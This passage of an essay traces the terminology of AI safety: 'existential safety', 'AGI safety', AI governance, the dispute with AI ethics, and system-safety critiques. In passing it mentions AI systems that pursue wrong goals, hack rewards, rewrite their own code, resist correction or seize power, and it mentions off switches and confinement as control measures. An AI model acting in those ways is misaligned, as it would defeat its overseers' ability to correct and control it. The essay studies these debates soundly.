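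In the post, Critch also scored areas of research by how much they help existential safety, though he called the scores entirely subjective. He gave 1 out of 10 to learning people's preferences, a central topic in alignment, and 1 to robustness in unfamiliar conditions, one of the five "Concrete Problems". Fairness got 6, and both accountability and interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) got 8. He gave the low scores mostly because companies will pay for that research anyway, since they can't sell a product that ignores its user or fails in the rain. Nobody in particular has a reason to pay for making many companies' systems coexist safely.

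Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Critch's post. He thought alignment would directly reduce the risk, because developers who can control what an AI is trying to do are less likely to release one that competently does something nobody wants. He also expected aligned AI to help with the problems between groups. Companies and governments could use it as individuals do, and AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies or help them draft agreements.

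Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make a society healthier, and might speed up its collapse. He thought AI systems also had to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing. He estimated that the largest share of existential risk came from failures other than a single system having the wrong objective.

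There is historical evidence for both sides. Critch and Krueger mention the 1987 treaty banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments agreed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also mention the First World War, when generals had machine guns and poison gas but no tactics to match. We can't infer much from either example about how quickly institutions could respond to AI. But the disagreement is a good argument for having two names. Christiano thinks alignment is one of the best routes to existential safety, and that would be hard even to state if the two terms meant the same thing.

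### Who took up the name

The name spread fairly quickly within the community. The blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* adopted Critch's distinctions in October 2020. Critch himself soon changed the name's meaning. In his November post, he defined AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". He pointed out that this was broader than the report's definition and closer to Bostrom's. The new definition also requires people to judge which outcomes are as bad as extinction, which is the argument he had wanted to avoid in September.

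The Future of Life Institute adopted a broad meaning too. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research into how AI could cause a catastrophe that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", such as extinction. It also includes arguments that the existing lists of technical problems are misguided, so it doesn't require agreement about methods.

The institute uses the name for a community of researchers. According to its *AI Existential Safety Community* page, professors can join to seek funding for their students, and other researchers can apply for travel support and invitations to workshops. In his member profile, Yampolskiy answers the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?", but he describes himself as an "AI safety and security researcher". The institute lists members' guest posts under *AI Safety Community*, including one from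 February 2025 on AI in education and keeping children safe online. A guest post is not an official definition, but it suggests that the meaning of the narrow name can broaden too.

The most scholarly use of "AI existential safety" is in a book chapter from Open Book Publishers, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline: A History of AI Existential Safety* (Burden et al., 2023). The chapter uses Critch's November definition word for word and divides the field's past into three eras.

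| Era | Period | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Early ideas | Up to about 2000 | Speculation by Turing, Good, Vinge and others about machines that outgrow human control |
| Beginning of formal work | The 2000s to *Superintelligence* in 2014 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom reason about AI as a rational agent that maximises a score, and the first institutes appear |
| Modern day | From shortly after *Superintelligence* | Experiments on learning systems, more money, and closer scrutiny of the earlier arguments |

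They put an "interlude" between the second and third eras on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that took off in 2012. They think deep learning helped start the third era because researchers could now see roughly what advanced AI might look like and run experiments on it.

This division works well as an account of ideas, but it would be misleading as a history of the name, since nobody in the first two eras called the subject "AI existential safety". Although the chapter uses the narrow name, its modern era includes test environments in which a simulated robot must avoid hazards, and Burden and colleagues say these environments are useful for self-driving cars.

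Their third era includes an objection from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, to the argument that advanced AI will be dangerous because most possible designs would be. Engineers don't pick aeroplanes at random, so an aeroplane is not likely to have a window open just because most possible aeroplanes do. Critch and Krueger's claim that most large changes to the Earth would kill us has the same weakness. They did say that careful development would lower the risk and that they couldn't tell how much care would be enough.

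### "AGI safety" and "notkilleveryoneism"

"AGI safety" is a simpler name that also excludes work on cars. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, gave three reasons in a post called *Branding* for preferring this name to "AI alignment". First, engineers and politicians already know and like the word "safety", whereas "alignment" means nothing to them at first. Second, much of the work isn't about alignment, including confining an AI, limiting it to small tasks and forecasting when AGI will arrive. Third, he found "value alignment" confusing even for the work it does describe. People value love, for example, but an AGI with good values should help them fall in love rather than fall in love itself.

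A commenter replied that military leaders in Washington distinctly dislike the word "safety". Another suspected that they accepted the word when it meant handling a gun properly and only feared that it meant banning guns. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has programmes called Safe Genes and Safe Documents, so at least part of the military seems comfortable with the word.

"AGI safety" restricts the kind of machine, while "existential safety" restricts the kind of harm. If an AGI injured one person, that would be a failure of AGI safety but not of existential safety. The opposite would be true of a fairly unintelligent machine that copied itself until it had used up the planet. When a writer suggested "AGI safety" in 2020 for an introduction to the subject, a reader objected that the term could include medium-sized failures. The writer answered that hardly anyone talks about medium-sized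 risks from AGI, and that putting "extinction" in a title makes the subject sound weird even to people in the field. Another reader replied that he had written about such risks, in a chapter that counted ten million deaths as a catastrophe.

Other people gave up on sounding respectable and used "AI notkilleveryoneism". The name began as a joke, but it has the advantage that companies are unlikely to apply it to making chatbots more polite. One forum member said he would happily rename the Alignment Forum after "AIdontkilleveryoneism" if somebody found a version that was easy to say. He worried that people who heard "AI existential safety" would mentally shorten it to "AI safety" and think of self-driving cars again. Someone replied that any name will get watered down if it becomes popular before the idea does, and that even "catastrophic risk" could end up meaning a few dozen deaths. This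 seems right, since "safety" and "alignment" had already been watered down.

### Too narrow or too alarming

An obvious objection to the narrow name is that many terrible outcomes are not literally existential. Burden and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems run companies and police forces in pursuit of targets like "reduce reported crimes", and slowly gain influence until people have lost most of their control. Humanity might survive this, in which case existential safety would have succeeded by the definition in Critch and Krueger's report. Critch's November definition could include such a future if it were bad enough, but neither definition covers an accident that kills ten million people and leaves the rest of the world able to recover.

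Critch and Krueger had already said that leaving a problem out was not a judgement on its importance, and that many of the same methods should help with smaller catastrophes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses a similar overlap to argue that the field shouldn't draw a sharp boundary between existential and other risks. The two positions are closer than they look, because Critch and Krueger also expected existing safety and ethics research to contribute to existential safety. They were separating goals more than disciplines.

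The other common objection is that the name invites people to dismiss the work as speculation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and says the scenario depends on dubious assumptions about technology and society. It recommends working on tangible, pressing problems, which could reduce any existential risk without making it an explicit priority. People in the field have also worried about this reaction. Hendrycks acknowledged in a later co-written post that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post then revisited much of the same research from the point of view of existential risk.

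Critch and Krueger knew about the stigma, which they blamed partly on science fiction, and they deliberately didn't argue that extinction was likely. Critch said the report would be as useful to a reader who put the chance at 1% as to one who put it at 30%. That is a reasonable answer to people who think the risk is small but real. It won't persuade those who think the whole scenario is confused, and a more modest name would only delay the disagreement with them.

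Whether working on tangible problems is enough depends on the earlier dispute about incentives. If Critch is right, companies will fix the failures that customers notice and neglect those nobody is responsible for, so someone has to keep asking about extinction directly. But he told people in his own community to stop getting angry at colleagues who worried about unfair loans, because those colleagues were also trying to get computer scientists to admit that their work could do harm.

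## AI governance, inside AI safety or beside it

If many companies' AI systems could cause a disaster together, as Critch feared, no company can prevent it just by improving its own product. Somebody has to work out rules that bind all of them. People who worried about advanced AI had discussed such rules for years before they settled on the name "AI governance" around 2018. They still disagree about whether it is part of AI safety or a separate field.

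### "AI strategy" and "AI policy"

Researchers discussed rules for AI early on. Hibbard wanted regulation and a monitoring agency in 2003, and Yampolskiy's 2011 paper on safety engineering proposed boards that could stop AGI research. In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote about "AI safety strategy", but by 2017 people often left out "safety" and said "AI strategy" or "AI policy".

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours used both "AI policy" and "AI strategy" to describe jobs. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, asked who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, and whether countries needed a treaty to prevent an arms race. He called such questions the domain of "AI policy experts". Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used both terms in the title of his guide for the same site, *Guide to working in AI policy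 and strategy*.

"Strategy" seems to have referred more to the earlier question of what anyone should be trying to achieve. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a forum post that its author no longer endorses, argued that "entangled and under-defined research questions" were holding the subject back. It called for people who could disentangle these questions, because until that was done there was little for other new researchers to do.

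Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, tried several names for the subject. In a 2017 talk in Boston he called for research on "AI grand strategy" and "global AI policy". For a talk at Stanford, he divided the subject into parts and gave the name "AI governance" only to the last part, on the global arrangements people should work towards. But the summary of that talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, also uses "the AI governance problem" for the subject as a whole, and this wider use prevailed.

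"Governance" had an advantage over "policy", which suggests governments. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, defined governance as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. A company's own rule about when to release a model is governance in this sense, even if no government was involved. Under his second definition, governance means a *good* set of such processes, usually ones that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

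### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda first drafted in July 2017, described the new field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". The field's task was to devise global norms, policies and institutions that would "best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI".

He divided the field into three parts and compared them to the work of building a new city. The first, the *technical landscape*, is like finding out the price and strength of steel. For AI, it includes forecasting which abilities will arrive and when. The second, *AI politics*, deals with conflicting aims, such as those of developers, residents and businesses in a city, or of rival companies and armies in AI. The third, *AI ideal governance*, is the master plan, or what people would build if they could agree.

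Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks, partly because he was writing for people who prioritized them, and he said this focus didn't imply that they were the most important. He listed four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow. New weapons could tempt a great power to start a war, or cause one by accident. Superhuman AI could have the wrong goals. Finally, competition could repeatedly force everyone to give up a little more of what they value to keep up.

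Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written mostly about the third of these dangers. Dafoe thought politics affected that one too, since laboratories in a race have less time for safety work. He considered the right institutions close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four. That is a strong claim, because it assumes that good institutions would also get the technical work done, and the agenda doesn't show that the technical problem can be solved, however much time and money institutions provide.

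### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Dafoe's groups changed names along with the field. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its history to the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford in 2017. It took its present name in 2018, when it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute. In its report for that year, GovAI said it had chosen "Center" partly to signal growth. It then had five full-time researchers and described the field as "in its infancy".

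GovAI left Oxford because its status there depended on Dafoe, who had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind. Oxford told him that he couldn't hold both posts. GovAI explained this in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* and added that most of its members already worked elsewhere and that a nonprofit would have less administration. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the change to June 2021.

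A reader of the announcement saw a conflict of interest, because GovAI studied how states should regulate AI companies and an employee of one such company was going to help lead it. GovAI answered that it would keep studying regulation, that industry would not have a majority on its board, and that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions. By the time GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. These measures deal with particular decisions, but they can't do much if researchers quietly avoid topics that would embarrass a colleague's employer.

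### Two views of the boundary

Dafoe's agenda states most clearly the view that governance stands beside safety. He wrote that AI safety deals with technical questions about how AI is built, while AI governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Both aim at beneficial AI, and he added in a footnote that the two names can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work needed to build it.

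The agenda nevertheless has a chapter called "AI Safety", inside the part on the technical landscape. The chapter covers what governance researchers need to know about safety without doing the technical work themselves. For example, people drafting rules need to know whether safety measures take many months at the end of a project, because a company in a race would then be tempted to skip them.

One kind of risk, which Dafoe called "systemic", doesn't fit the division well. He described how AI could upset the military balance so quickly that countries stumble into nuclear war, even though no system has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one. He discussed this risk in the safety chapter, but the remedy is largely governance, because he explained the danger by saying that countries might not have time to develop the norms and institutions they would need.

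On the other view, safety is the goal, and engineering and governance are both means to it. Road safety includes speed limits and driving tests as well as brakes. A common definition of AI safety likewise includes developing norms and policies in addition to technical research. This view also fits the earlier history better, since Yampolskiy's proposal for AI safety engineering included review boards.

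Dafoe, a political scientist, probably gave his own work a different name because of how "AI safety" was used in the works he cited to explain it. These include "Concrete Problems" and the research priorities of Russell and colleagues. "Concrete Problems" had listed policy as a related problem, outside the five it called AI safety.

The difficulty for the second view is that governance covers much besides safety. Dafoe's agenda covers unemployment, inequality and what values humanity would want its institutions to pursue. A country could have AI that never harmed anyone and still let a handful of owners keep all the wealth the AI produced. Calling that a safety problem would make "safe" mean little more than "good". It seems more accurate to say that the fields overlap. A law that requires companies to test dangerous models belongs to both, a tax on AI profits belongs only to governance,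 and an experiment on reward hacking belongs only to safety.

### Grants, courses and jobs

The choice of name has practical effects, but funders have been inconsistent about it, and the same researchers could count as working on safety or governance depending on who funded them. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute counted even an economist among its "AI safety research teams". GovAI reported that in 2018 Dafoe's group received $276,000 from the same institute and worked with a collaborator on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund.

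Suppose a donor has set aside $1 million for AI safety and receives two applications, one to study how a model works inside and one to draft a treaty. The treaty project is eligible only if governance is part of AI safety, and in that case the donor has to compare two projects that have hardly any methods in common. Whether governance counts also affects estimates of how much the world spends on AI safety, so two estimates aren't directly comparable if only one includes policy work.

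Whether governance counts as part of AI safety affects which topics students learn together. GovAI's 2018 syllabus on AI and international security was meant for newcomers, for people from AI, and for people from international relations. Its readers could be expected to have an interest in arms races, whereas a general AI safety course that includes governance has to cover both arms races and reward hacking in the same few weeks. Its students would learn less about each, but they would be more likely to notice that an arms race leaves less time to solve technical problems like reward hacking.

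Employers use the names "AI governance" and "AI safety" to attract different applicants. At its relaunch, GovAI advertised for research fellows from "a range of disciplines" to work on "AI governance". A lawyer might answer that advertisement but ignore one for an AI safety researcher, assuming it was for programmers. The older word "strategy" was also still in use, since Dafoe by then headed DeepMind's "Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team".

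### "Technical AI governance"

Some work is both technical and about institutions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 paper by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, uses the term "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. Such work can show where rules are needed, help judge whether a proposed rule would work, and provide ways to enforce it. The paper's list of open problems covers testing models, giving outsiders enough access to check them, and verifying developers' claims, among other topics.

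A treaty that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, for example, would need inspectors. They would have to tell whether a data centre was being used to train a forbidden model or just to answer customers' questions, preferably without seeing the owner's secrets. Engineers would have to design a reliable test for this, but the test would have no purpose without the treaty.

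The hybrid name is awkward for anyone who wants "exclusive" categories, but the need for this kind of work was already clear to Dafoe. In his agenda, he asked how far outsiders could observe whether an AI was safe, because agreements between countries would depend on such observation.

### MIRI changes its strategy

MIRI's change of strategy was more striking. By its own account, the institute set out in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. In 2023, it adopted a main objective of getting the major governments to agree to halt progress towards such AI.

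MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave the reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024. He wrote that the institute had lost hope in its own main research programme by the end of 2020 and later became more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time. The public was also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a meeting on AI by asking the participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

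If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan with better odds. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as MIRI's "new top priority". In May, MIRI (2024) ranked policy, communications and "technical governance research" above technical alignment research.

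According to a dissenting note in Bourgon's update, MIRI's real advantage was still research, and it should do technical work to help regulators set safety standards. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing the research. Both objections are reasonable, since skill at mathematical logic doesn't carry over to lobbying. But they are weaker if MIRI was right that the research couldn't succeed in time, which was the main point in dispute.

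Under Dafoe's division, MIRI had mostly moved from AI safety to AI governance. Bourgon, however, wrote that MIRI had often changed its approach but had always had the same goal, a safe transition to a world with smarter-than-human AI. By his account, the institute was still working on AI safety.

The distinction could affect MIRI's income. In December MIRI (2024) reported reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, but it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund policy and communications. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the argument for it was simpler. Donors who left might still think that policy is part of AI safety but doubt that MIRI would be good at it.

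### The two names in 2025 and 2026

People now sometimes list "AI governance" beside "AI safety" and sometimes include it under that heading. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in what they called "AI Safety & Ethics". Given four main areas of research to choose from, 25 people chose governance, 32 technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (which studies technology together with the people who use it) and 10 normative work. These numbers don't show how common the inclusive view is, because Bo and colleagues welcomed people who might feel excluded by narrower definitions of AI safety and recruited mainly at a conference that brings the different groups together. Citing Reuel and colleagues, they also wrote that AI safety had expanded to include technical AI governance, which is a narrower claim than that it includes all of governance.

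"AI governance" has also become a common term in business. IAPP's *Key terms for AI governance* (2023), a glossary from an association of privacy professionals, has 99 entries in its updated version, including "accountability", "AI audit" and "bias". Someone who knew the term only from this glossary could take it to mean a company's arrangements for using AI responsibly. This use may not have come from Dafoe, since companies already knew the terms "corporate governance" and "data governance".

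GovAI uses "AI governance" for something between the two. It says its central focus is on threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, including more extreme ones in future, but it also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy because it thinks the solutions are connected. Others use the term "advanced AI governance", which *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, defines as the study of how to govern increasingly capable systems. Adding "advanced" narrows the term much as "existential" does in "AI existential safety", so readers know that the subject is not mainly audits. The review also finds that people in these debates are often unclear about their key terms.

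## The case for a wider meaning, from AI ethics and safety science

While some people were looking for narrower names, other researchers thought "AI safety" was already too narrow, because the community that first used it had left out things that belonged in it. Some of these critics came from AI ethics, which studies the moral and social effects of AI in use, such as bias and loss of privacy. They wanted the term to cover every harm from AI. Others came from safety science, and complained that AI safety researchers were ignoring what engineers had learned from decades of plane crashes, nuclear accidents and faulty medical machines.

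### The quarrel with AI ethics

The study of bias in AI began outside AI safety. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces it to data mining researchers, who became aware of the problem over the previous fifteen years or so. Interest grew after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software that courts used when deciding whether to hold people before trial. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into a conference, founded in 2017 and now called FAccT.

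By then some researchers were already objecting to talk of the distant future. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, recalled watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI, where researchers often insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues. Conn's account isn't neutral, since Conn worked for an institute that had just funded long-term research, but it suggests that the dispute is at least as old as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

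Five years later, Andrus and colleagues found three communities that hardly talked to each other. AI safety researchers worried about extinction, and tried to forecast AI's future abilities and match its objectives to human values. Researchers in "Fair ML" (fair machine learning) worried about inequality, and worked on mathematical criteria for fairness and ways to hold people accountable for what a system does. Roboticists worried about accidents, and used control theory to show, for example, that a self-driving car would stay within safe limits even if another driver did something unexpected.

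Accidents seem odd in the third group, because "Concrete Problems" had defined AI safety in terms of accidents in 2016. Andrus and colleagues meant physical mishaps, but they still saw AI safety as the field that worried about extinction. They weren't all outsiders to that field, since one of them, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, worked at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley. So the broader meaning had not fully caught on, even among computer scientists who knew the literature.

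They criticised all three communities for reducing social problems to whatever their own techniques could solve. They thought the AI safety community considered society only when humanity's survival was at stake, and relied too much on thought experiments about robots that turn everything into paperclips. In a companion paper, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) warned that the communities' names "ought not be taken too seriously". Everyone agreed that AI should be safe, fair and able to work without constant supervision, but they disagreed about what those words require of a design.

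An alignment researcher studying a program that selects job candidates might ask whether it is pursuing the employer's real goal or only a crude stand-in for it. A fairness researcher might ask whether equally skilled men and women have the same chance of an interview. If the employer wants to hire only men, the program could pursue that goal perfectly and still deny equally skilled women the same chance.

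The disagreement had become bitter by 2025, when *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) described a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere". The paper connects this atmosphere to the way people present existential risk as the defining concern of AI safety, and to the field's ties with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that we should give great moral weight to the far future. People who work on safe AI but share none of these beliefs can feel that the name excludes them. Some critics even doubt that the AI safety community has contributed anything of its own. The paper cites a 2023 post by the linguist Emily Bender for this view. The post's title calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical, and the history supports her on that point, because the communities began separately.

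The critics mainly object that concern with hypothetical future inventions draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject questions about risk from such inventions, especially when they have this effect. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy, and the title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety.) They also quote a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the AI safety community had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and did not engage with work outside its own ideology and disciplines.

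Critics who call extinction risk a distraction assume that attention to it reduces attention to bias. That may be true of a minister who has only one afternoon to spend on AI, but it is less obvious over several years, because a law requiring companies to test their models could help with both problems.

Some people in the founding community similarly complained that ordinary computer science could attract money under the name of safety. Each side thought the other was taking attention that its own problems deserved.

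The critics also accuse companies of "safetywashing", a term modeled on "greenwashing", which means advertising more concern for the environment than a company's conduct supports. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini warn that if AI safety covers only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. For example, a company might fund research on superintelligence while lobbying against a law on the hiring software it sells today.

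A broad definition can also help companies deflect criticism. If politeness counts as safety, a company asked about extinction risk can respond that its chatbot rarely insults people. Safetywashing is therefore a reason to ask which harm a company means by "safety", but only a weak reason to prefer one definition over another.

### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most careful argument for the broad meaning. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems, regardless of how large the harm is or when it occurs. Research on disinformation, biased face recognition, or companies that train models on artists' pictures without permission therefore qualifies as fully as research on how a superintelligence might seize power.

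Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even this wide meaning excludes plenty of research on the ethics of AI, because that research has some aim other than reducing harm. Their examples include work on who has the legitimate power to make a decision, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how technology could make new forms of political representation possible. They would also exclude research on explaining a program's decisions if it aims to satisfy people's right to an explanation rather than to prevent future harm.

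They next claim that researchers say they hold this conception but act on a narrower one. Philosophers distinguish the *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from the *operative* concept, which determines how they apply a word. A teacher might sincerely say that she marks for understanding when she mostly marks for neat handwriting.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini show what researchers profess by quoting general definitions of AI safety, including those from "Concrete Problems", Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Wikipedia. Their evidence of the narrower concept includes the Alignment Forum's statement that it exists above all because misaligned AI may be the greatest danger civilisation has ever faced. A 2024 paper by several prominent researchers describes "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to human survival or control. They cite the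 Wikipedia article as evidence of both concepts, because after its broad definition it says that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

This evidence is not strong enough to support the claim. Better evidence of which concept people really apply would be which papers conferences accept, which projects funders support and whom companies hire. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mostly offer a second set of definitions and mission statements, which is still evidence of what people say. Some of the supposedly broad definitions are also narrow in other ways. "Concrete Problems" covers only unintended harm, and Georgetown's definition covers only research in machine learning, which leaves out treaties. A safer conclusion is that researchers profess several different concepts.

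That doesn't affect their main argument, which is about what "AI safety" *ought* to mean. They use a method called conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask what a concept is for and then which version would best serve that purpose. They want a concept of AI safety to explain why the research everyone already accepts as AI safety belongs together, and to help reduce harm. They then compare the Safety Conception with the "Catastrophic Conception", the view that the field is mainly or only about catastrophes from future systems.

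On the first purpose, they argue that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models and uses much the same methods whether the harm is large or small. A language model writes hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the text in its training data. A definition that put these two faults in different fields would hide what they have in common. A concept broader than the Safety Conception would include projects unrelated to harm, and it is hard to see what would unite them.

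The argument about reducing harm rests on a comparison between two imagined research communities. In the first, funders rank every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. In the second, funders and governments consider only future catastrophes. The second community will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm because that harm is current or not catastrophic, and it will leave some useful experts out of the discussion.

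They add that the Catastrophic Conception encourages gatekeeping. Suppose two papers report similar experiments on a current model, but only one argues that the results will still hold for future, more powerful systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that paper counts as AI safety, although its experiments are no better. The people who add such an argument are mostly those who already believe in the danger.

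The Safety Conception also sorts research by aim, so it has a milder form of the same problem. If two engineers run the same test, one to prevent harm and the other to improve a product, only the first is doing AI safety. The problem is milder because it is much easier to explain how a test could prevent some harm than why it will work on a machine nobody has built.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument compares what a single field would achieve, when what matters is the total harm prevented by all fields. If AI safety researchers ignored bias, researchers at FAccT would still study it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best answer is that a field's boundaries also affect whom outsiders treat as experts. If a government asks "AI safety experts" for advice and the name covers only catastrophes, it may not invite anyone from FAccT. This is a good reason to worry about who gets invited,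 but the government could also solve the problem by inviting both groups under their own names.

They conclude from this argument that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, that companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should support projects that never mention catastrophe. A name like "AI existential safety" would not satisfy them, because they object to any separate discipline for existential risk.

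### A count of published research

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied what AI safety research covers in practice. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems". They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers. To stay in the sample, a paper had to be mainly about AI, give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and offer lessons beyond one narrow application.

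They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a program learns to recognise animals from photographs, some of which are mislabelled. The second was lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers, and the third was systems whose designers misunderstood what was required. The rarest was "undesirable behaviour", such as an agent that rewrites its own code or resists correction. This group included the papers that directly discuss existential risk.

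Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than its common association with existential risk suggests, and that it is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They think the association can drive away researchers who come to safety from another direction, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the danger of extinction against safety measures in general. They still call existential risk a significant area of research and don't want anyone to stop studying it.

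The count shows a large peer-reviewed literature on making AI more dependable. It is weaker evidence about what "AI safety" means, because the search terms partly determined the result. A search for "robust" and "machine learning" will return many papers on noisy data, written by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. Someone who uses the name for preventing extinction would say that most of them aren't. The sample also leaves out the forums where people who fear extinction publish much of their work, and most papers that had not been peer-reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps.

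The search also left out the terms "fair", "bias" and "accountable", so it probably missed much of AI ethics. The research it found covers a broad range of engineering problems. This breadth gives the Safety Conception some support against the Catastrophic Conception, but it can't show that research on discrimination already counts as AI safety.

### What safety engineers would change

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare the work on noisy data to reliability engineering, which tries to make parts that seldom fail. They take this as a sign that AI safety belongs with the older safety disciplines. Specialists in *system safety*, a branch of safety science that developed around complex and increasingly computerised machines, would conclude the opposite. The first lesson that *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, is that high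 reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

In a later paper, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology gives an example of each half of this lesson. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because crews get live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Face recognition can be extremely accurate and still do great harm if the people using it want to persecute a minority. In both cases, safety depends on the whole system, including the people, organisations and rules around the software. An accident can happen even when every part works as specified.

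Dobbe's 2022 paper applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
|---|---|
| Reliable parts don't guarantee safety | Look for hazards in the whole system |
| A chain of events can't fully explain an accident | Set limits on what software, people and organisations may do, and enforce them |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down what the system must achieve, what it can observe and what it assumes |
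| Operators' errors come from their working environment | Change the environment, and let people notice and undo mistakes |
| Reliable software can still be unsafe | Check whether anyone has worked out what the software should and shouldn't do |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Keep watching through audits, investigations and reports |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Make it safe for staff to report problems |

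Dobbe uses a Dutch scandal to illustrate the third lesson. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, and the country's data protection agency found that the authorities had used software to classify people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In system safety, whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of how the process works. He argues that this system used information the authorities had no right to use, did not account for the effects of a false accusation on a family, and had no safeguards. Better software might have led to fewer false accusations, but anyone wrongly accused would still have needed a way to challenge the decision.

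Dobbe had made a related criticism of "Concrete Problems" with Inioluwa Deborah Raji. In a short workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), they took three of the five problems and looked for real cases of each. Dobbe was already citing the paper in 2022, with the date 2020.

For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how their drivers behaved but rarely did, and American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven into a truck in Florida without braking. The driver could have taken control at any time, but he had come to rely on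 the system and was not ready to act. In both crashes a human was supposed to be the backup, and the investigators were at least as interested in why that backup failed as in the software's mistake.

As an example of negative side effects, Raji and Dobbe chose Netflix, which faced a lawsuit for exposing private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. "Concrete Problems" had described side effects as something the designer fails to foresee. Raji and Dobbe argued that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because it falls on other people. They also counted harms from building a system as side effects, such as badly paid work labelling disturbing images.

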